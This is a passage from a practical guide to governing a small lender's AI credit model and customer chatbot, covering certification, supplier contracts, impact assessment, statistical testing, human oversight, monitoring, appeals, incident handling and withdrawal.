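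Clients may withhold some material as confidential, including source code and raw data. The certification body must then decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit cannot go ahead. The software company could therefore obtain a certificate without any auditor having looked at the model's code.

A certificate is more credible if a national accreditation body has checked the certification body that issued it. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria. UKAS, the British accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI in January 2026 (Saxton, 2026, *A blueprint has to choose*). An unaccredited certificate may be based on a careful audit or only on a completed form and a fee, and the buyer can't easily tell which. The lender should look up the certification body with the national accreditor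 and confirm that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, not just security certificates.

### Numbers, costs and time

Reliable counts of certified organisations are hard to find, as are independent figures for the cost and duration of certification. Few-Wiegratz, writing for SureCloud, says organisations can realistically be ready for certification in 90 days under certain conditions, but SureCloud sells compliance software and has an interest in making the work look manageable. The 90 days also exclude the audits themselves.

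As a rough estimate, if each of the 38 controls took three days to write up, put into practice and support with evidence, the lender would have 114 days of work. Ninety calendar days contain about 64 working days, so it would need two people working almost full time. It would also need an internal audit and a management review, which are of little use until the system has run long enough to produce records. A company that already holds a security certificate would need less time because it could reuse its procedures for documents, audits and training.

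The larger cost probably comes later because, as Saxton points out, adopting the standard means keeping the management system running after the consultants have gone. A lender with two AI systems may find this hard to justify unless customers or investors ask for the certificate. It could still use the clauses as a guide and spend the audit fee on testing the credit model.

### What the certificate leaves open

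If the software company shows the lender an accredited certificate, the lender should first read the scope, because the company chose it. Under the standard's definitions, an "organization" can be one part of a larger company, and "top management" then means the people who run that part. The certificate might cover the team that builds fraud-detection software and leave out the team that built the credit model.

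Even if the credit model is in scope, the company set its own risk criteria, as it could under the AI RMF. The auditors would check that the company had documented its limit on wrongful refusals, tested the model against that limit and obtained approval for the remaining risk, but they would not tighten the limit. If a system fails the organisation's own criteria, Annex B advises the organisation to reconsider the intended use or manage the deficiencies, but the standard has no general rule against using the system.

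The company may also have excluded controls. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to name the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on, so the lender knows which document to ask for. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A company therefore misuses its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if it cites it to advertise a credit model as "certified". Certifying the model itself would require a separate product scheme, which could use the management-system certificate to avoid repeating work.

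Defenders of management-system certificates reasonably reply that a product test expires with the next update. If the software company tests version 4 of the model in January and releases version 5 in March, the January results describe a product that the lender no longer uses. The model can also get worse without an update, because the economy changes and the applicants change with it. A working management system continues to apply through these changes. The company would assess the risks of version 5 before releasing it, test it against its release criteria, tell the lender what had changed and monitor the results.

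This is a strong argument for having a management system, but a weaker one for relying on the certificate alone. Auditors check the system only once a year and in samples, so the lender cannot be sure that it was working in March. A well-run system can also apply a poor standard consistently. With a tolerance of four in a hundred, the model could wrongly refuse 1,600 of the lender's applicants every year without a nonconformity. Before buying the model, the lender should ask for the certificate, the Statement of Applicability and the test results for the exact version it will use. The contract should require new results with every update.

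## Work before release: dividing duties, assessing impact and testing

Before the credit model handles a real application, the lender should get several things from the software company, including test results for the exact version it will use. It should ask for them all before signing the contract, while the company still wants the sale.

### Dividing duties with suppliers

A sensible rule is to give each duty to the party that can carry it out. Both parties need to test the model, because the company can try it on borrowers from many lenders, but the lender has to find out how it performs on its own applicants.

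Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank should validate a model it buys even if the supplier keeps its code, data or methods secret. Sound practice is to learn about the model's design, the data its developers used and its performance, and to keep checking its output against real outcomes. Three US bank regulators jointly issued the guidance in April 2026. It contains the model-risk principles mentioned earlier, which cover the credit model but not the chatbot. The guidance is not enforceable and mostly concerns banks with over $30 billion in assets, so a small lender would follow it by choice.

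The lender should ask both suppliers for the same information, but it will probably get much less for the chatbot:

| What the lender asks for | Software company, for the credit model | Language-model company, for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Consumer loans to individuals, with a list of unsuitable uses | A general usage policy that does not mention this lender's loans |
| Description of the data | Years, regions and types of borrower, and who is missing | A broad summary |
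| Test results | Error rates by applicant group, for this version | Scores on general tests with few questions about loan terms |
| Known limits | Unreliable for people with short credit histories | A warning that the model can give false answers |
| Notice of changes | 60 days, with new test results | Notice when an old version closes, perhaps none for smaller changes |

The description of the data matters because it can show gaps that test scores miss. If the software company built the model only on borrowers from years of low interest rates, the data has no examples of how people repay when rates are high, and a good test score from those years won't show how well the model works in those conditions. Notice of changes matters because an unannounced change can quickly affect many applicants. If the company replaces the model on a Friday evening without telling anyone, 800 applicants will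 have received recommendations from an untested version by the end of the following week.

Vought encourages federal agencies to record much the same information about AI they buy, including its known capabilities and limits and the origin of its data. He also recommends contract terms that prevent dependence on one supplier and stop the supplier from training its commercial products on government data without permission. The lender should want both terms too. If it could not switch suppliers, it would have to accept a bad update.

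The lender can usually test the model without seeing its code. According to the Federal Reserve's guidance, comparing a model with other models may be more practical than evaluating its theory. The lender could build a simple points-based model from its own past loans, run both models on the same loan applications and have an experienced officer read the files where the results differ. If the software company also refuses to describe its data or share test results by group, the lender should buy a different model.

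The company behind the chatbot's language model has too many customers to test it for each one's use. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires such companies to give businesses that build on their models information about capabilities and limits, and to publish a summary of the training content. This helps, but even with a complete list of the training data, the lender could not tell whether the chatbot will state the lender's early repayment charge correctly.

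The lender therefore takes on the duties that the language-model company cannot carry out. It has to write the chatbot's instructions, supply the current loan terms and test the answers. It should specify a fixed model version in the contract if the supplier allows that, and otherwise keep a set of test questions and rerun them often. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, a bank may likewise adapt the scope and frequency of its checks based on how fast a model changes, whether its answers vary and how much the bank relies on a third party.

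### Assessing the impact on people

With this information the lender can write the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. ISO/IEC 42005, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in May of that year, gives guidance on the process and on the contents of the document, with a template in an annex. Its official scope includes organisations that only use AI, so the lender can follow it as easily as the software company can. The lender's two assessments, much shortened, might contain these entries:

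| Entry | Credit model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recommend approval or refusal of consumer loans | Answer questions about loan terms |
| Affected people | Applicants, their families, loan officers | Customers, and people who decide not to apply because of an answer |
| Benefits | Faster decisions, less staff time | Answers at night and at weekends |
| Foreseeable misuse | An officer re-enters an application with a higher income until the model approves it | A customer treats an answer as a promise |
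| Harms | Wrongful refusals, loans that people cannot repay | A customer pays a charge she did not expect |
| Measures | Officers decide short-history cases, the system flags repeated entries | A link to the exact loan terms under every answer |
| Sign-off | Chief executive, after an independent review | Head of customer service |
| Next review | In 12 months, or before any new version | In 12 months, or before any new power to act |

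The entry for benefits should include who receives them. If the credit model saves ten minutes per application, the lender saves about 6,700 hours a year, or the work of roughly four employees. Wrongful refusals cost applicants $200,000 a year. A single total of benefits minus harms would make the project look excellent and hide that the lender's savings come at the applicants' expense.

The assessment also needs to compare the model with how the lender works now. Vought reasonably requires agencies to document the possible effects of both using AI and not using it. If loan officers working alone would wrongly refuse 600 people a year, the model prevents 200 of those refusals. If they would wrongly refuse 300, the model wrongly refuses another 100 people to save staff time, and the lender needs a much better reason to buy it.

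Two parts of ISO/IEC 42005 are easy to skip. One covers the places and languages in which people will use a system. If a fifth of the lender's customers write to the chatbot in Spanish, an assessment based on English questions misses the risks to those customers, which are probably greater than the risks to the rest. The other covers scales of impact and thresholds for sensitive uses. The lender should define a serious chatbot error so that the people who later count errors don't argue about each one. For example, it could define one as an answer that could cost a customer more than $50 or stop an eligible person from applying.

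The standard also includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits, which covers factors such as fairness, reliability, safety and privacy, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005* (2025), the catalogue page for the British edition. The list is useful when a team runs out of ideas, but it is a poor substitute for asking people. The team will probably learn more about how loans go wrong from an hour with the staff who answer complaints.

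The lender should draft the assessment before signing the contract and complete the assessment once the test results arrive. The testers can also use the draft to see what to look for.

### Testing against limits fixed in advance

Before any testing, the lender should write down what it will measure, on which data, and what result counts as a failure. The data should come from the lender's own past applications, and from a later period than the data behind the model, because a model nearly always does better on cases like those its developers used. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues built a small lending model from the records of 528 people. It was 91.7% accurate, but they checked it only by rotating parts of the same data, and they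 caution that the results may overstate how well it would do elsewhere. Vought advises agencies to make sure that suppliers do not train their systems on the test data, so the lender should withhold some of its test files from the supplier.

To test for wrongful refusals, the lender can run the model on past borrowers whom its officers approved and who repaid, and count how many it would have refused. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the model would have refused 16 of 2,000 such borrowers, or 0.8%. This rate is an estimate from a sample, with a margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate found and n is the number of people. (The factor 1.96 gives a range that contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests.) Here the margin is 0.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be 1.2%, and the lender cannot conclude that the model is within the limit. With 8,000 borrowers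 and the same rate, the margin falls to 0.2 points and the model just passes. Running a model on old files costs little, so the lender has no good reason to test only 2,000.

This test leaves out the people whom the officers refused. Only the random sample of approved loans described earlier would cover them.

The lender should also compare approval rates across groups of applicants. Suppose the model approves 60% of a large group and 45% of a smaller one, a ratio of 0.75. The four-fifths rule, a common screen, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The strength of that sign depends on the size of the smaller group. The table treats the 60% as exact, which is close enough if the larger group is very large.

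| People in the smaller group | Approval rate with margin | Range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45%, plus or minus 7 points | 0.64 to 0.86 |
| 2,000 | 45%, plus or minus 2 points | 0.71 to 0.79 |

With 200 people, the lender cannot tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8, though it can tell that the gap is real, because even the top of the range, 52%, is well below 60%. With 2,000 people, the whole range is below 0.8. About 1,060 people would be just enough to show that the ratio is below 0.8.

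The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 US guidance on hiring and is not part of Regulation B, the main US rule against discrimination in lending. Regulation B did contain a more general "effects test", which prohibited neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harmed protected groups. The test was first published in 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an article by NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the test's removal. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule deleting the test, effective 21 July. The bureau had already stopped using the approach in supervision and enforcement, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes, and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

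The deletion may not last. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

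The lender should keep the comparison whatever the courts decide, because a large gap is often the first visible sign of a fault in the data. It should treat 0.8 as a reason to investigate, not as a pass mark. A ratio of 0.75 may reflect real differences in income, and a model with a ratio of 0.95 can still refuse many good borrowers in one group and approve many bad ones. Comparing wrongful refusals among people who repaid helps distinguish these cases. US lenders generally may not ask consumer loan applicants about their race or sex, so they usually have to estimate them, for example from names and addresses. This adds error that the margins above don't include.

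Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If the lender makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The lender should therefore choose the most important comparisons in advance and check any surprising result on fresh data before acting on it.

For the chatbot, staff can draw 300 questions at random from those that customers have asked and check each answer against the published loan terms. Even if they find no serious errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%, because a chatbot with that rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of giving 300 good answers in a row. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate this limit as about 3/n after n tests without an error. The 200 questions suggested earlier for a medium-risk system would leave a possible rate of 1.5%.

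If the chatbot answers 20,000 questions a year, a 1% rate of serious errors means 200 customers get a seriously wrong answer. To bring the possible rate down to 0.1%, staff would have to check 3,000 answers without finding a serious error. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours, compared with ten hours for 300 answers. Checking 300 seems enough for a chatbot that only explains terms, provided each answer links to them. One serious error in the 300 would raise the possible rate to about 1.6%, so the lender should decide before testing whether one error means the chatbot fails.

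The rule of three works only if the questions are a random sample and the chatbot stays the same. A random sample will contain few attempts to trick the chatbot, so staff should also write some, such as a demand that it confirm a lower interest rate. They should report these results separately, since 5 failures in 50 hostile questions do not mean that one customer in ten gets a wrong answer. A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, so staff should ask the most important questions several times.

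### Designing human oversight and testing it

The tests so far cover only the software. The lender also relies on its loan officers to catch the credit model's mistakes, so it should test whether they do.

Laws rely heavily on human oversight, but research on it is limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, describes most of this research as controlled studies with artificial tasks or conceptual arguments. Gaudeul and colleagues ran one of the experiments closest to the lender's case. In the summer of 2023, they had 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany each choose between applicants in 12 pairs, for loans or for jobs. The applicants were real people who had earlier played a lending game or added up numbers for money, so the researchers knew how each had performed. They paid the professionals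 according to how a chosen applicant had done.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest received recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

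The warning did not make the professionals more careful. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Professionals who worked alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while professionals using the generic AI discriminated against women and Italian applicants. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, but its bias still affected their choices. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so blind obedience does not explain the result. Most of them would have earned more by always following the recommendation. In interviews afterwards, participants put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

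The experiment is limited as evidence about the lender because the average payment was about €5, nobody lost a real loan, and the researchers measured discrimination across many choices rather than whether a reviewer caught a particular mistake. It is still strong evidence against assuming that a human check will remove a model's bias. In its summary, the European Commission (2025) goes a little further and says that oversight may perpetuate discrimination.

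Other studies find more deference to machines, but the finding depends on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily, and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their jobs. Loan officers may therefore do better than the laboratory results suggest, at least if their employer rewards care, but speed targets could easily make them behave like the online workers.

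Officers' behaviour can also change after a promising start. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later returned to their old habits. It also cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer, so even experts can be misled.

The same work sets out conditions for real oversight. Reviewers must know that they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, not be penalized in their careers for overriding it, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. The career condition is probably the hardest to meet. If the lender ranks its officers by applications handled per day, an officer who stops to question a recommendation lowers her ranking.

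The lender can also have officers write down their own view before they see the recommendation. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research which found that measures that force people to think first reduce over-reliance on AI, but that people like them less than easier designs. Writing down a view also takes time, and the officers have only about six minutes per application. The lender could reserve this method for doubtful cases, where human judgement is most valuable according to HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending decisions. If 16 applications a day got 20 minutes each, the other 144 would still get more than four minutes each.

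The lender can test the arrangement by planting mistakes. Over a month, a manager puts deliberately wrong recommendations in 50 copies of old files and mixes them into the normal work, making sure that no real customer receives a decision based on them. If the officers catch 30, the catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. That would be enough to show that oversight works some of the time but should not be described as a guarantee.

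The manager must also count the correct recommendations that officers wrongly overturn. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 400 people a year and its other 39,600 recommendations are right. Officers who catch 60% of the wrongful refusals correct 240 errors. If they also overturn 2% of the correct recommendations, they add 792 new ones. More overrides can therefore increase the total number of errors, so the lender should record the reason for each override and later compare the outcomes.

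Nobody approves the chatbot's answers one by one, so its test is simpler. A member of staff poses as a customer who reports money trouble or asks to speak to a person, and checks whether someone answers, how soon, and whether that person can correct what the chatbot said. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI known to be right most of the time but not always. A customer reading the chatbot's answers is in much the same position, but with less training and no colleague to ask.

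### Deciding on release

Someone now has to decide whether the system goes into use, and test reports alone do not settle that. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, would have developers start from the claim that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk. They would then have to support the claim with an argument and evidence, and pass explicit approval gates. The full method would be a lot of work for a small lender, but a two-page version would work. Each sentence in favour of release would cite a test result, a contract clause or a named person's duty, so unsupported sentences would be easy to spot.

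Kapusta and colleagues also count gaps in the understanding of risks among the residual risks that remain after controls, a useful correction to the usual list. The lender's decision paper should therefore include the missing data on refused applicants alongside the measured error rates.

The person who signs should be able to stop the project and should not depend on its success. For the credit model, the chief executive should sign rather than the head of consumer lending, who owns the system and gains from faster decisions. Vought tells agencies to let trained, accountable officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, which avoids delay. On that principle, the head of customer service can sign for the chatbot.

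An independent reviewer should comment first. The Federal Reserve's guidance calls this "effective challenge", which depends on expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. Small firms often have an analyst with the expertise and independence but no standing. Letting her send comments straight to the board, without her manager's edits, partly solves the problem at no cost.

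The remaining risk is acceptable if the results are within the limits set in advance, with the margins included, and if the people who bear the risk have some way to get a mistake corrected. The lender should also be able to show that applicants are no worse off than under the present process. It should refuse release if any of the following is true:

- the system fails a limit, or the test was too small to tell
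- the supplier will not provide test results for the version on offer
- the use would break the law
- officers cannot override the system in practice
- nobody is willing to sign

An organisation that decides against full release can still release a system for limited use. Suppose a credit model predicts repayment well, but the lender cannot yet rule out that it would wrongly refuse too many applicants. The lender could use the model only to recommend approvals and let officers decide every other application. If the model recommended approving 60% of applications, officers would confirm 96 a day. At two minutes each, this would leave them about 12 minutes for each of the other 64. Knowing that the model had not recommended approval may influence the officers, so the lender should mix these files with some that the model would approve.

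The Federal Reserve's guidance also allows for cases where a bank urgently needs to use a model before it finishes validating it. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. This is reasonable if the permission has an end date. Without one, the bank may still be using an unvalidated model two years later.

### Common failures

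A very common failure is to write the impact assessment after the decision. If the lender signs a three-year contract in March and dates the assessment in May, the assessors can hardly conclude that it should not buy the model. An auditor can quickly spot the problem by comparing the two dates. The lender can prevent this problem with a contract clause that lets it cancel without penalty if the assessment or the tests go badly.

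Another mistake is to rely on tests that use only the supplier's data. The supplier may report its results honestly, but for borrowers whose incomes, loan sizes and credit histories differ from those of a lender's applicants. If the lender accepts those results without further testing, it has no evidence of how the system performs for its own applicants.

Teams also tend to loosen a limit after a result exceeds it. For example, a team that set a limit of 1% and measured 1.3% might decide that 1.5% is more realistic. There can be good reasons to change a limit, but whoever signs off on the risk should see both the old and new limits and approve the change in writing.

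Specialists can also approve their own parts of a system while nobody tests the whole. Kapusta and colleagues describe how a security team may look only for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks only the machinery, so neither discovers that a manipulated input can make a robot move dangerously. At the lender, the security team might confirm that outsiders cannot break into the chatbot's server, and the lending team that its answers match the loan terms. A customer could still persuade the chatbot to promise her a loan at half the usual rate, because each team assumed the other was testing for that.

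## Work after release: monitoring, incidents and withdrawal

A credit model can get worse without any update, so the lender has to keep checking it for as long as it is in use. Methods for monitoring a model in use are less settled than methods for testing it before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, found that practitioners agree monitoring is needed but lack trusted standards for doing it.

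### What to watch

The lender can watch five things, which differ mainly in how soon they show a problem.

| What to watch | Credit model | Chatbot | When a problem shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Applicants' incomes, loan sizes, blank fields | Topics and languages of questions | The same day |
| Outputs | Share of refusals, by branch and applicant group | Answers without a link to the loan terms | The same day |
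| Staff overrides | How often officers depart from the recommendation, and why | How often staff correct an answer | Within a week or two |
| Complaints and appeals | Disputed and reversed refusals | Customers who say an answer misled them | After some weeks |
| Outcomes | Missed payments on approved loans | Charges that customers did not expect | After some months |

Outcomes are the best evidence, but they arrive last. If the lender counts a loan as bad after three missed monthly payments, the model will have handled at least 10,000 more applications before the first bad loan appears in the figures. The random sample of approved loans should also continue after release, because the lender sees outcomes only for loans it made.

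Override figures are easy to misread, because a low rate can reflect either a good model or careless officers. People who run AI systems seem to worry about such problems more than researchers do. Human factors took up a larger share of the comments at NIST's workshops than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest this could mean that the subject is underexplored.

Monitoring can do harm, because chatbot logs contain whatever customers type, including account numbers and details of illness or divorce. The lender should remove what it does not need and delete the rest after a fixed period. For a medium-risk chatbot, checking 50 answers a month and reading complaints carefully would probably be enough.

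### Setting alarms

An alarm needs a threshold that triggers it and a named person who must respond within a time limit. Organisations often have only the threshold. One participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

Suppose officers normally override the model in 5% of cases, or 40 of the 800 applications in a week. The weekly count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(800 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6. If the lender sets the alarm at two standard deviations (below 28 or above 52), it will get a false alarm in about one week in 20. At three standard deviations (below 22 or above 58), it will get one about every seven years but will miss smaller changes. The two-deviation limits seem better here, since investigating an alarm might take a manager only an hour or two.

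According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. A single case of the chatbot revealing another customer's balance is serious enough that it should trigger an alert, even if its other answers that week were perfect.

### Measuring drift

Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance. A common measure of it in consumer lending is the population stability index, which compares the present spread of applicants across score bands with the spread that the lender expected:

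PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the lender adds up the results for all the bands. Suppose that when the lender tested the model, 20% of applicants were in the low band, 60% in the middle and 20% in the high band, and that the shares are now 40%, 45% and 15%.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
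|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.288 | 0.043 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| Total | | | | | 0.196 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and changes in different bands cannot cancel out. Lenders usually treat an index below 0.10 as stable and one above 0.25 as a reason to act, but these thresholds are only conventions. A result of about 0.20 calls for an investigation. In this example, daily applicants in the low band have doubled from 32 to 64, and the lender should find out why even though the index is below 0.25.

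The first check should be for a data fault. For example, if a new application form asks for monthly income but the model is built for annual income, thousands of applicants will appear to earn a twelfth of their actual income.

The index does not show the direction of a change. If 40% of applicants were now in the high band and 15% in the low one, the result would be the same. It is also unreliable for small samples. With ten equal bands and 160 applications a day, a daily index would exceed 0.10 by chance alone on more than one day in 20, so the lender should calculate it weekly or monthly.

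A more serious limitation is that the index can stay near zero while the model gets worse. If a large local employer starts cutting jobs, people with the same incomes and credit histories as before become less likely to repay. Their scores do not change, so the problem will show up only in repayment outcomes.

### Appeals against refusals

A refused applicant often knows something that the lender does not, such as that a debt in her credit file belongs to someone with the same name. An appeal lets the lender find out. The refusal letter should give the main reasons and explain how to appeal by phone, online or at a branch. An officer who had no part in the first decision should read the file before seeing the model's recommendation, and should have the power to approve the loan. If the officer just runs the model again on the same data, the applicant will get the same answer. A deadline of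 five working days seems reasonable, because someone borrowing to repair a car cannot wait a month.

This need not take much staff time. If the lender refuses 16,000 people a year and 2% appeal, it has 320 appeals. At 45 minutes each, they take 240 hours, or six weeks of one officer's time.

Suppose the officers reverse 80 of the 320 appealed refusals. The lender cannot conclude that a quarter of all its refusals were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. A low number of appeals would not show that the model works well either. The lender estimated 400 wrongful refusals, so even if all 80 reversals were among them, appeals would have corrected only one in five.

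The reasons for the reversals are more useful than their number. If 30 of the 80 involved mixed-up credit files, the lender should search its other refusals for the same fault and reopen any affected cases without waiting for an appeal. It should then correct the estimate in its risk assessment. If the new estimate exceeds the limit the lender set before release, whoever signed for the model has to decide again whether to keep it in use. The lender should also compare the applicants who appeal with those it refuses. If recent immigrants make up a fifth of refusals but hardly any appeals, the appeal form may be hard for them to use.

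### Changes that call for a new assessment

Repeating every test after every small change would soon persuade staff to hide changes. The lender can instead decide in advance how much work each kind of change requires:

| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| The software company releases a new version of the credit model | Repeat all tests and sign again |
| The lender raises the score needed for approval | Recalculate wrongful refusals and compare groups |
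| Officers get half as much time per application | Repeat the test with planted mistakes |
| The lender starts offering student loans | New impact assessment and new tests |
| Early repayment charges change | Update the chatbot's text and test questions about charges |
| The chatbot gets a new power to act | Classify it again, then assess and test it as a new system |
| Someone corrects a spelling mistake on the form | Record it |

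Changes to working time are probably the easiest to miss because the software stays the same. A manager who cuts the time allowed for each application from six minutes to three may not realise that she has weakened a control.

The lender may also not hear when the chatbot's language model changes. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners found it hard to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and to check new features against their own policies before using them.

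A nightly test can catch many silent updates. Suppose staff keep a bank of 1,000 questions with known answers, and a program sends the chatbot 50 of them, chosen at random, every night. If an update makes the chatbot wrong on 5% of such questions, the chance of at least one error on the first night is 92% (1 − 0.95^50). If it is wrong on only 1%, the chance is about 40% on the first night and 92% after five nights. Using the same 50 questions each time would be much less effective, since a model that answers them correctly one night will probably do so again the next. A sudden change in the length or style of the answers is also a sign of a new model, even if every answer is right.

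When the lender finds such a change, it should repeat the 300-question test from before release. Until it has the results, it can limit the chatbot to quoting the published loan terms. It should also ask the supplier whether the new version sends, stores or uses customers' conversations differently.

### Defining and handling incidents

An incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone or breaks a limit the organisation has set. The lender should record near-misses too. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

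The same guidance defines an incident more narrowly than the lender needs. Its definition covers significant actions that AI agents take without instruction, and excludes actions that result from an outsider's manipulation. This makes sense in guidance about loss of control, but if a customer tricks the chatbot into showing her someone else's account, the account holder needs help just as much as if the chatbot had shown it unprompted.

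Severity levels save argument on the day. The lender's might be:

| Level | Credit model | Chatbot | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | One wrongful refusal, which an appeal corrects | A wrong answer that cost nobody anything | The owner records it and reviews all such cases monthly |
| Serious | One fault affects ten or more applicants | An answer that cost a customer over $50 | The owner tells the chief executive and the supplier within a day |
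| Critical | The model refuses nearly everyone from one town | The chatbot reveals customers' data | Whoever notices has the system switched off at once |

Staff should save the evidence before anyone repairs the fault, including the inputs, outputs, logs, version number and any instructions given to the system. A technician who corrects the data and restarts the model before saving it may destroy the only evidence of whom the model wrongly refused.

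The EU AI Act has a related rule. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 covers serious incidents. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives these deadlines for telling the authorities:

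- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure

These deadlines are outer limits, and the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

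The duty to report falls mainly on the software company, but under Article 26 the lender must immediately tell the company, and then the authorities, about any serious incident it finds. Delay could harm both, because the 15-day reporting period may run from the day the lender learned of the incident. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offers a form that the lender could use for practice before the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027.

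Many of the credit model's mistakes would probably never reach a regulator this way. The provider very likely has to report a breach of fundamental rights if the model refuses women because they are women, but wrongly refusing 400 people more or less at random may not count as a serious incident, even though the total harm may be larger. Article 73 also does not require anyone to tell the applicants. A baseline should fill both gaps by having the lender write to everyone affected by a serious or critical incident, explain what went wrong and offer a new decision without making them reapply.

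### Gaps in incident guidance

US guidance on AI incidents is still incomplete. Nelson (2026) explains in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that NIST's main guide to incident response, SP 800-61, is for cybersecurity incidents. The guide does not fit cases where a model wrongly refuses applicants and no attacker is involved.

In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on the problem with more than 400 participants, and in November it published their views in a report, IR 8621. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), the bulletin that announced the report, lists areas for further work, including monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and dividing responsibilities between model developers, deployers and users. The division of responsibilities is the most pressing for the lender, because if the chatbot gives wrong answers after an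 update, the lender has the conversations, the language-model company has the model, and neither can easily find the cause alone.

The new guidance may not help the lender much. At the workshop, NIST proposed to start with attacks on AI systems and with harm from misuse and malfunction, "particularly to national security and public safety". Wrongful loan refusals don't threaten national security or public safety, so the lender should settle the main questions by contract, including who investigates, how quickly the supplier must answer and how long each party keeps its logs.

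Learning from other organisations' incidents is also difficult. Rao and colleagues cite research that found each public incident database uses its own criteria, and workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. News outlets may cover a chatbot that insults a customer but will probably miss less visible failures, such as a credit model that refuses too many people.

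### Withdrawing a system without stopping the service

A lender that cannot work without its model will hesitate to turn it off. Tolomia reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026) that US bank examiners now ask about "kill switches" in routine examinations. Providing a switch is easier than working without the model. At half an hour per application, two officers working without it would have 640 people waiting by the end of the first week.

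The lender can use the simple points-based model it built for comparison as a fallback. If that model wrongly refuses 480 people a year rather than 400, using it for a month means about seven more wrongful refusals, which is much better than leaving a faulty model on. However, the fallback must not share the fault. If the credit files are corrupt, both models will fail, and the lender will need its contingency plan for working by hand.

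A withdrawal could go as follows:

1. An officer switches to the fallback and notes the time.
2. Officers set aside any recommendations from the faulty model that they have not yet acted on.
3. The owner tells staff, the supplier and the applicants who will have to wait.
4. Officers reopen the decisions made since the fault began, starting with refusals.
5. The lender keeps the logs and documents for as long as an applicant could appeal or sue.
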